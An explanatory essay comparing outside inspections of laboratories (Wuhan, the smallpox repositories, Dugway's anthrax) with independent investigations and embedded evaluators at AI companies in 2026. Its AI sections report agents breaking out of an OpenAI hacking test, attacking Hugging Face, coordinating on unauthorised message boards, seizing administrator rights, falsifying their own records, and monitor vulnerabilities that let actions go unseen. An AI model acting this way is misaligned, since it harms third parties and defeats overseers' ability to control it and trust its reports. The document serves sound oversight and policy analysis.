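The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, but the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, has sent outside experts into the kind of laboratory such inspectors would want to see. In February 2021 a WHO-assembled team visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the Chinese city where doctors found the first known cases of COVID-19. Other WHO teams regularly inspect the only two laboratories authorised to keep the smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO had no power to compel access to any of these laboratories. The smallpox teams learned far more about the laboratories they visited than the Wuhan team did, mainly because they had a narrower question and the hosts had agreed beforehand how to answer it.

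### A joint study with China

In May 2020 WHO's member states asked its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, to help identify the animal source of the virus that causes COVID-19 and how it reached people. Their resolution mentioned "scientific and collaborative field missions" but gave nobody the right to enter a laboratory or demand its records. WHO and China agreed in July that Chinese researchers would do the first studies and that an international team would review them and help plan more. That summer WHO experts also questioned the Wuhan Institute of Virology's leading coronavirus researcher, Shi Zhengli, and her team by video, according to China Daily's *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021).

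According to the joint report (WHO, 2021), WHO picked ten scientists from applicants and government nominees and sent the list to China, which replied two weeks later that it had no objection. WHO had looked for experts in epidemiology, statistics, virus testing, food safety and animal health, but had not listed laboratory safety auditing among the required skills. One of the ten, Peter Daszak, ran EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organisation that had worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. He knew the institute's research better than most outsiders, but he also had a stake in its reputation. WHO reviewed the members' declared interests and decided that none of them compromised the study's independence.

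The international side had 17 members, including staff from WHO and the World Organisation for Animal Health, and the Chinese side also had 17. Each side supplied a leader, and all 34 members had an equal say in the conclusions. Half of the people writing the conclusions therefore came from the host country, whereas chemical weapons inspectors write their own conclusions.

### Three and a half hours at the institute

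The international members arrived on 14 January 2021 and spent two weeks in quarantine, working by video. For the next two weeks, health rules required them to agree every visit and interview in advance. They had planned to settle the list of places by 24 January, ten days before they went to the institute. How much notice the institute had hardly mattered, because they were asking about events there in late 2019. People had suspected the institute since early 2020, and an unannounced visit would not have recovered anything lost since then.

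Thirteen experts spent three and a half hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology on 3 February 2021, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO China Team Visits Lab at Centre of Conspiracies*. The visit notes, in the annexes to the WHO (2021) report, list eight institute scientists who met the experts, including Shi Zhengli. Members of the Chinese team were also present, and the notes record no private interviews. They include a warning that interpretation and note-taking may have introduced errors.

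The laboratory director, Yuan Zhiming, showed the visitors the institute's maximum-security laboratory. But Shi's group had done its pre-pandemic coronavirus research in laboratories with lower safety levels, as she told *Science* in 2020, and the notes record no tour of those. Another senior scientist, Wang Yanyi, described the institute's work and asked the visitors to support its application to become a WHO reference laboratory. Shi then gave a long talk on bat coronaviruses. Her team had collected about 19,000 samples and found coronaviruses in 13% of them. It had also combined parts of different bat viruses in experiments.

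The notes list the visitors' questions about a possible accident under the heading "Conspiracy theories". The institute's staff answered that nobody had had an unusual respiratory illness in the previous year, and that stored blood taken from everyone in Shi's group in April 2019 and March 2020 contained no antibodies to the virus. They said that outside auditors came every year and had found no problems. They also said that a spreadsheet of samples had gone offline because of more than 3,000 cyber-attacks, and that the laboratory had never held a virus close enough to the pandemic one to be its ancestor.

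All of this may be true, but nothing in the notes indicates that the visitors saw the blood results, the audit reports or the spreadsheet. An institute where an accident had started the pandemic might have given the same answers, either to conceal it or because its managers did not know. If such an institute would give them nine times in ten, and a blameless one always would, hearing them should multiply the odds of an accident by 0.9, which barely changes them. Having an outside laboratory retest the stored blood would have provided much better evidence, as long as someone could confirm whose blood it was.

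### The records China did not supply

The team's workplan included requests for some of the relevant records: sickness absences in late 2019 among staff at Wuhan's main research and diagnostic laboratories, any antibody results, and access to Chinese coronavirus researchers' databases of viruses and genetic sequences. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian microbiologist on the team, told Reuters soon after the trip that the team had also requested the raw data on 174 patients who fell ill in December 2019 but had received only a summary.

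WHO kept requesting information after the team went home. More than four years later, China had not provided the health records of laboratory staff or the documents on biosafety in Wuhan's laboratories, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). When it released the assessment, WHO (2025) said that China had also withheld hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients and more detailed information about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets. The laboratory and market records could help to test whether the virus came from a laboratory accident or from animals.

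### "Extremely unlikely"

Six days after visiting the institute, the joint team announced that a laboratory origin was "extremely unlikely", the lowest grade on a five-point scale of opinion that the team described as arbitrary. The team rated transmission through an intermediate animal as likely to very likely, direct transmission from the original animal host as possible to likely, and transmission through frozen food as possible.

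Some of the team's reasons did not depend on the visit, such as the fact that the genetic features that had aroused suspicion also occurred in natural viruses. Other reasons relied heavily on the laboratories' own accounts, including that no laboratory had a record of a closely related virus before December 2019 and that no staff had fallen ill or developed antibodies. In favour of a laboratory leak, the team noted that laboratory accidents do happen and that the institute had sequenced the virus's closest known relative. Another Wuhan laboratory, run by the city's disease control centre, had moved on 2 December 2019 to a site near the Huanan market, where many of the early patients had links.

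The team proposed follow-up studies of the other three routes but not of the laboratory route. The Washington Times (2021) reported that, according to the joint team, its study had not focused on whether Wuhan's laboratories had mishandled a virus. That fairly described the mandate, but it makes such a confident rating harder to justify. The team could have reported that it had found no sign of an accident and had been unable to check.

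"All hypotheses remain on the table," Tedros said on the day the report came out, in a statement republished by WOAH, the World Organisation for Animal Health. He added that the team had not assessed the laboratory route extensively enough, and offered to send specialists. The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, had already objected that Beijing had apparently helped to write the report, according to *WHO Wuhan report leaves question of coronavirus origins unresolved* in The Nation (Thailand). In July Tedros proposed audits of laboratories in the area of the first cases, and China rejected the plan within a week.

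The international members have described the visit in different ways. In February 2021 the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2021) quoted Dwyer as calling the institute impressive and apparently well run. Daszak said he had met more openness there than he expected. But in August the team's international leader, Peter Ben Embarek, told a Danish television documentary that his Chinese counterparts had at first wanted no mention of laboratories in the report. He said they gave way on condition that it did not recommend any specific studies of a possible laboratory origin. If he is right, the lack of follow-up studies was partly a concession to the host, and readers of the report could not have known this. Other international members defended their work in *Nature* the same month, saying that questioning the laboratories at all had gone beyond their original mandate and that the answers had given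 them no leads to pursue.

WHO then set up a permanent advisory group on the origins of new diseases, with 27 members, including a Canadian biosafety inspector. In June 2025 the group concluded that the available scientific evidence best supported an animal origin. It said it could neither rule out nor prove a laboratory accident without the missing information. Six of the group's members had served on the 2021 joint team. Four of them put their names to the new report, although they had shared in the earlier "extremely unlikely" rating. The other two, Yang Yungui of China and Vladimir Dedkov of Russia, asked WHO not to list them as authors.

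The 2021 visit supports only a few modest claims. The institute's scientists denied that there had been an accident and gave some details that someone could later check against records. Their most secure laboratory looked well run fourteen months after the outbreak began. These findings don't make a laboratory accident much less likely. China's refusal to share records doesn't make one much more likely either, since China also withheld the market data, and obstruction had proved a poor sign of hidden weapons in Iraq. The advisory group had also failed to get everything it asked for from Germany and the United States.

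### Five days at the smallpox laboratory

Vaccination had wiped out smallpox by 1980. The two remaining authorised stocks of the virus are at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and at the Vector institute in Siberia. Soviet hosts kept Western visitors away from Vector's smallpox floors in 1991. A 2007 resolution by WHO's member states requires WHO to inspect both sites every two years and publish the reports with sensitive details removed.

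The smallpox laboratories know in advance when WHO will inspect them. WHO schedules the inspections during the annual maintenance shutdown, when staff have disinfected the laboratory and inspectors can enter areas that are hard to reach while people are handling live virus. However, this means the inspectors don't see anyone at work. In Atlanta in May 2017, they partly made up for this by choosing a recorded transfer of material from CDC's video archive and comparing it with the written procedures (WHO, 2018).

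That inspection covered 16 headings from a European laboratory safety standard, including staff training, waste treatment and the inventory of viruses. The inspectors could record a remark or good practice as an observation, or grade a problem from priority 1, where an improvement was advisable, to priority 3, where the laboratory had to act immediately. Both laboratories had accepted the scale, and they update a self-assessment form before each visit. Two people from the Russian laboratory attended as observers but had to leave when the inspectors conferred. Since each laboratory can watch how WHO treats the other, either would probably notice if the other got an easier inspection.

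| | Wuhan Institute of Virology, 2021 | CDC smallpox laboratory, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could an accident in late 2019 have started the pandemic? | Does the laboratory store and handle the virus safely? |
| Time on site | 3.5 hours | 5 days, including a full day inspecting the buildings and equipment |
| Agreed standard | None | 16 headings and a common rating scale |
| Evidence | Talks, a tour and spoken answers | Logbooks, procedures, incident reports, video and a tour that included the virus store |
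| Who wrote the conclusions | A joint team, half of it Chinese | WHO's inspectors |

The inspectors closed nine of the 13 earlier findings they reviewed and left the other four at least partly open. One open finding concerned an isolation hospital for staff who might catch the virus. Part of it stayed open because the inspectors had asked for, but not received, the test procedure that showed whether fumigation disinfected the patient rooms. CDC therefore had a reason to produce the document before the next visit. The Wuhan team had no rule for keeping a question open until it received the relevant documents, and it gave its lowest rating to the laboratory route without seeing the records that could have tested it.

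A safety standard also breaks a broad claim into things an inspector can see, such as a filter, a door seal or a trainer's signature. CDC could admit that a signature was missing without much embarrassment. The laboratories have good reason to cooperate, because they need other governments to tolerate their stocks. In 2024, WHO's member states approved keeping the virus, and they plan to review that decision by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. That need for tolerance would also give a laboratory a motive to hide a serious failure. An inspection scheduled during a shutdown would be a poor way to discover a forbidden experiment. The 2017 inspectors checked the store and its logbooks, but their report does not mention testing what was in the vials.

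These inspections also cannot show that nobody else has smallpox. In July 2014 American officials announced that six vials labelled as smallpox virus had been found at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland, which was not allowed to keep it. Tests confirmed that the vials contained smallpox DNA, Infection Control Today reported. CDC's director, Tom Frieden, said that this should never have happened and that the institutes would search their whole campus, according to ISHN (2014), a trade magazine on workplace safety.

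WHO has not always kept to its two-year timetable. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*, a list of the published reports, shows a gap of four years and eight months at Vector, from February 2019 to October 2023, a period that included the pandemic. Publication can also be slow. The 2017 report on CDC is dated 11 months after the visit, and the report on the May 2022 visit has a WHO reference number from 2024. The latest inspection of Vector ran from 3 to 8 November 2025. According to WHO, inspectors who visited CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026 found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan to deal with lesser problems.

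### Live anthrax from Dugway

Federal inspectors also visit American laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs, and they have stronger legal powers than WHO. The inspectors, most of them from CDC, can arrive without notice, go anywhere in a registered laboratory and copy any relevant record. They normally visit at least once every three years. They have inspected a laboratory at the Army's Dugway test range.

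For about a decade Dugway sent other laboratories anthrax spores that its staff believed they had killed with radiation. The recipients used them for purposes such as testing germ detectors. In May 2015 a company in Maryland grew live anthrax from one of the samples. Defense Department investigators then found live spores in 17 of the 33 batches still in stock at Dugway. The department eventually traced suspect shipments to nearly 200 laboratories, in all 50 states and nine other countries. It found no sign that anyone had caught anthrax from them.

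Dugway's staff had tested the batches for live spores before sending them out and believed the results, so they were not hiding anything from the inspectors. But the investigators found that Dugway had tested too little of each batch, among other faults. If ten live spores survive in a vial, for example, and a technician tests one-twentieth of the contents, the chance of missing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

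Federal inspectors were unlikely to catch this however often they came. The rules on dangerous germs covered live anthrax but exempted spores that a laboratory had killed, so inspectors had little reason to check the killed spores. The records would not have helped much either, because staff believed the batches were dead and listed them that way. An inspector would have had to question the killing method or test whether a fresh sample would grow.

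The inspectors had also had a warning in June 2014, when CDC discovered that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax that one of its laboratories had failed to kill. The federal inspection programme later counted ten incidents between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill dangerous germs completely, and auditors working for Congress found eleven more. The error at Dugway was discovered only because a customer tried to grow the material it had received.

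## The outside investigation at OpenAI in summer 2026

In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, language models that work through a task on their own. Some of them broke out of the test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. As with Dugway's live anthrax, those affected noticed first. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

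OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate on its premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They planned to stay two days but spent six there over three visits, and OpenAI gave them more access each time. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how their understanding changed between visits, so readers can see roughly how much the extra access helped.

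### Seven questions about eighteen days

METR had just published its own proposal for such investigations, which The Decoder summarised in July. METR asked AI companies to log every case of agents acting against their users' intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It had already counted 44 such cases at the major developers. It wanted investigators to establish what the agents had done, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the company's remedy would work. METR thought this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower inquiry could provide basic facts sooner.

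The agreement of 29 July was for a narrower inquiry.

| Access METR proposed in July | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | One of the two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol, responsible for about 5% of the activity |
| Complete transcripts, or a way to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
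| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreement |
| Remove parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the agreement |

The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had encouraged them. OpenAI had requested the last one. The investigators were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the quality of the company's own investigation.

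OpenAI also set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model had first gained administrator rights over one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face came on 13 July. The investigators' evidence supported the end date, but the agreement did not let them check the start date. Both dates are reasonable limits for a study of the attack, but they leave out weeks that matter for judging whether OpenAI had its agents under control. OpenAI had said in a conference presentation that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July.

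The investigators reviewed the logs at OpenAI's offices. They had no direct access to its data systems and had to request the data they wanted. They could also ask to speak to staff. They could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the activity, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident and closed to its own researchers as well. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would do the same again, or something worse, in a similar situation.

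OpenAI could redact any information in the report that was not already public, apart from a general description of the terms. When it did, OpenAI and METR tried to agree on wording that told readers something was missing. METR states on the first page that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The noted redactions include some details of how the main model was trained and used. The private version had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so many of the others are paraphrased. This arrangement is much better for readers than unmarked redactions, because they can usually see where information is missing.

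### What each visit added

The evidence consisted of a copy of the message board on which the agents had secretly coordinated and a set of transcripts, each recording the actions and reasoning of a single agent.

| | 29–31 July | 5–6 August | 15–16 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | About 80, then about 200 more | The same set of about 285 | About 1,300 in total |
| Message board | A partial copy, then all 1.2 million entries late on the last day | All entries | All entries |
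| AI analysis allowed, in tokens (pieces of text) per minute | 40 million | 180 million | 400 million |
| Investigators' view of the evidence | Too uncertain for confident conclusions | Might be missing important events | Close to complete for the agreed subject and dates |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the first visit, the investigators did not know how much this search had missed. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to find out, but offered to continue without it as long as their report described the gap. OpenAI accepted, saying that collecting everything would take much longer.

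On the second visit, the investigators checked how complete their transcripts were. They drew 100 random messages from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could match only 3 of those 15 to a transcript of whoever wrote them. OpenAI later searched more carefully and matched 6 of the 15. It then repeated the check on about 300 attack messages and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. On 12 August it invited the investigators back to examine a fuller set.

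The investigators had asked for similar data nine days earlier and had not received it. By 12 August OpenAI had a draft report in which they warned that most of the relevant activity was missing, and METR says the company arranged the third visit to address that limitation. The smallpox inspectors in Atlanta had similar leverage when they left a finding open until the laboratory produced a document.

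OpenAI chose the new transcripts by a simpler rule, taking those from the test in which an agent had interacted with the main message board between 7 and 13 July. An outsider can work out what such a rule would miss, but this is much harder for a search based on a list of suspicious signs, even if the host compiled the list in good faith.

The additional transcripts filled gaps and corrected some mistakes. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the message board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually for a single agent, which had issued roughly a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active. After the second visit they were still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was, but with nearly all the transcripts they could see who had written and read each message,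 and reconstruct projects involving dozens or hundreds of agents. They also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in at least 96 transcripts.

This was a natural experiment, with the usual weakness that several things changed at once. The investigators had more time and ten times as much computing power as at the start, and they had learned what to look for. The falsified records, which turned up in about 7% of the final set, suggest that this mattered. If the rate was the same in the earlier set, about 20 of those 285 transcripts contained falsified entries that the investigators missed on their first two visits, even though they had run an AI search through the whole set for attempts to deceive people. New interviews probably explain little of the improvement, since the investigators had already spoken to about eight of the nine researchers on the first visit.

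More transcripts must still have helped a great deal in finding rare behavior. If three agents had done something much worse than the others, a random selection of 285 of the 1,300 transcripts would have included a transcript from at least one of them only about 52% of the time, and someone would then have had to notice the behavior.

### Tracing a hundred messages

The investigators repeated their test on the third visit. An AI assistant took 100 randomly chosen messages from the week of 7 to 13 July and searched the transcripts for the action in which an agent wrote each one. It found that action for 93 messages. For six more, it found the likely author but not the action, mostly because part of that agent's record was missing. It could not trace the last one. METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

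The sample supports that figure, but only narrowly. If 4.7% of messages had come from agents missing from the transcripts, a sample of 100 would still contain at most one such message about 5% of the time. The best single estimate is that 99% of messages came from agents in the transcripts. But a sample of this size could easily miss a small group of agents. The board held about 63,000 messages, not counting the files that agents shared. If a few missing agents had written 300 of those messages, a sample of 100 would include none of the 300 about 62% of the time.

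The test also counts only agents that wrote something, so it doesn't measure how many read the board and acted on it without writing anything. An agent's transcript may also be incomplete even if it was found. Allowing for lost and truncated records, METR thought it had slightly over 90% of the activity.

Some agents communicated in places the test could not reach. The investigators found evidence of this but believed it was a small minority of the traffic. OpenAI estimated that the main board, which the agents had set up, held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on its host system. METR had a similar impression but had not examined the question carefully.

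Both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI, so the test compared one set of the host's records with another, much as nuclear inspectors do when they audit a plant's accounts. To hide an agent from the test, OpenAI would have had to remove the agent's transcript and messages, and probably other agents' replies. The investigators saw no sign of this. OpenAI also formally attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, which the investigators could not fully check.

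The agents were a more likely source of tampering than the company. They sometimes tried to delete or edit messages on the board, though the investigators never saw an attempt succeed. But by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board, and OpenAI did not make its copy until the next day. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed much but could not rule it out. Inspectors in Iraq and Syria had to worry about what the host might do to the evidence during the notice period, whereas at OpenAI the agents under investigation had been able to interfere with it before the host made a copy.

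### Analysis by one of the models involved

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, and the three investigators could not have read them in six days. They gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI, but METR took no payment for the investigation. The agents produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked what they could, but they had too little time to use much of the output from three of their twelve searches of the full set.

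The analysts made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When an agent gave a misleading description of a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, the analyst's account did not make clear that the description was deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

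GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR noticed no specific instance of the model lying in its analysis, but could not rule it out. Inspectors in the 1967 uranium tests at Oak Ridge similarly depended on the host's instruments, but OpenAI had no evident plan to deceive anyone, and the investigators could go back to the original text when something looked wrong. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) treated the episode as a test of the idea that people can use AI to defend themselves against AI, and thought the result counted against it. METR's view was more mixed, because it could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

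These weaknesses affect some conclusions much more than others. METR reports that hundreds of agents joined the attack and that they often recognised they were doing something nobody had authorised. OpenAI had no reason to invent that, and a sympathetic analyst would have played it down. METR's finding that the agents rarely seemed interested in deceiving people, as opposed to automated checks, is less secure, because a sympathetic or dishonest analyst would have reported it whether or not it was true. METR acknowledges that its searches could have missed much clearer examples of such interest, particularly if there were only a few.

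### Criticism of the terms

OpenAI commented on four successive drafts, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR says in a footnote that it was aware its report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. This concern influenced its judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies for its other work.

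Readers can guess which way the pressure influenced the report, but not which sentences it changed. METR deserves credit for telling them about the pressure, since the Wuhan report included no such warning.

US senators from both parties wrote to OpenAI on 9 September. Richard Blumenthal (2026) complained, citing *The New York Times*, that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data on only a single week. The agreed window was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts came from its last week, so the complaint is close to the truth. Blumenthal added that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts and suggested that the operation was broader than OpenAI had admitted. Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details" about the incident, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate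 Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. Hawley sent the company 16 questions, TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* reported, and Blumenthal's questions covered the restrictions on the investigators.

METR's statement about redactions covers only information that was important to METR's conclusions, so it does not really answer Hawley. A detail could matter a great deal to a senator without bearing on any of the seven questions.

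Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the incident to a plane crash and said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the investigation in this way (Fortune, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). Fortune argued for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence. METR could not compel OpenAI to provide anything. Its main leverage was the right to describe the terms and, as the third visit showed, the prospect of publishing a report that listed what was missing.

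The investigators defended the exercise. Greenblatt (2026) called the access to staff and to about 1,300 transcripts "an excellent precedent" in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood's summary of the report. METR added that OpenAI had brought the investigators in while its own inquiry was still under way, and that OpenAI's researchers had been forthcoming during an unusually busy period. This is a fair defence of how OpenAI behaved once the terms were set, because the company gave the investigators more time and data than it had promised, and they used both to produce an account that embarrassed it.

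The critics have the better case about the terms. Because the main model was switched off and the agreement did not cover its training, the investigators could describe one week of misbehaviour in great detail but could not find out what caused it or how likely it was to recur. METR had included both questions in its July proposal. It never presented the shorter inquiry as a substitute for them, and it listed at length what it had left out. People who hear only that outsiders investigated OpenAI may still assume the investigation covered everything.

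### The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring

METR and Redwood carried out another review at OpenAI during the same weeks, each sending one researcher from 21 July to 11 August to examine the company's internal system for monitoring its agents for misbehaviour. Soni and Mehraj reported for Reuters in October that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some of the technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises. The escorts were OpenAI employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relayed a CNBC report. AI companies worry that outside evaluators could carry their secrets to rivals, and these rules would make it harder to take files away.

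OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary that the company could redact. Unlike in the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. They explained that the pilot was not meant to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public, and said that they expected more openness in future reviews. (OpenAI signed agreements with several outside assessors in November.)

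In the pilot that summer, the two organisations could study OpenAI's safeguards but publish little about them. They could publish more than 80 pages about the attack, but that investigation did not allow them to assess the safeguards. OpenAI may have found it easier to give the researchers access to its code because little of what they learned would become public. The pilot was probably more useful to OpenAI's engineers than to outsiders trying to judge the company. If OpenAI had removed a serious finding from the summary, readers would not have been able to tell.

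According to the summary, the researchers had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. They had assessed the system as it stood on 21 July or earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked.

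## Evaluators stationed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and had to ask the company for every file. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI agreed to let outsiders stay longer as embedded evaluators, assessors who work inside a company for weeks or months. Until then outsiders had mostly assessed AI companies remotely, either by testing models before release, which OpenAI has allowed since GPT-4, or by checking what a company had written about its own safety for mistakes.

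### Checking a company's argument on paper

In summer 2025 Anthropic drafted a report arguing that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful acts that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. On 20 August Anthropic gave METR the draft, including the passages it planned to remove before publication. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also read a critique by another team at Anthropic and asked staff questions in a shared chat channel.

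METR then asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on, for example that nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests. METR wanted to compare the answers with the beliefs of employees who had not seen them. Anthropic advertised for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's.

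In one answer, Anthropic had said that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to hide them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

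METR would have struggled to discover this by testing the model. Researchers often distinguish black-box access, which lets outsiders send a model questions and read its answers, from white-box access, which also lets them examine the numbers inside it. Neither gives outsiders the training records or contact with the people who ran the training, and METR needed those to learn what had happened to the chain of thought.

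METR agreed that the risk was low, partly because the models were not very capable. Its final review listed three significant objections and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier version. Anthropic had the right to check the review for confidential information and changed nothing. But METR said that it had often had to assume Anthropic was answering in good faith, and that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. It could test the claims in the report but had little chance of discovering anything Anthropic had left out.

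Reviews of this kind have continued. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

### A pilot that companies could leave in silence

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, with the full chain of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI at work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop.

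The companies had no right to approve the report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. However, until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw without any public mention. Readers therefore can't tell whether any company other than the four known participants joined and then withdrew.

A silent exit makes an industry look safer than it is. If each company has a 20% chance of a serious problem, and half of the companies with a problem leave while all the others stay, only 11% of the remaining companies will have a problem. Anyone who treated the published report as representative of the whole industry would underestimate the risk by nearly half.

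METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced which redactions it challenged. It left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solid nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies on safety. Those choices may have been necessary to get all four companies to take part, but they made the report least useful to readers who wanted to know which company was the most dangerous.

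The same spring, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. This was already close to embedding an evaluator in the company, though the work covered only a small part of Anthropic.

### Six desks at Anthropic

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the progress of their models and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the same day by promising "employee-like access" for outside assessors. Later that month AI executives and President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that includes independent evaluation but does not explain how to do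 it.

The evaluators then had to negotiate terms with the companies. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Anthropic's position seems to have softened within days.

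On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic withholds the architectural details because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

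METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. That should discourage Anthropic from removing something merely because it is embarrassing.

So far only METR has these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. First-tier evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may criticise. Third-tier evaluators also get access like an employee's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats,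 is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

Starting new evaluators under tight restrictions makes some sense, since they may misunderstand what they see or mishandle secrets. But Anthropic decides who moves up, which gives a first-tier evaluator hoping for promotion a reason to be agreeable. If Anthropic blocked that evaluator's report, the public might never know it existed.

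### Four narrower assignments at OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, each with its own subject. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research at length.

Apollo's team of six has four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers, that tough tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and a second stay of about eight weeks is planned for early 2027. Goodfire will examine models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

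| Term | METR's team at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | One agreed subject for each organisation |
| Tools and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, data and records; no access to Slack, the internal messaging system |
| Staff | May share information as with a colleague | Apollo and Transluce talk to people OpenAI has approved |
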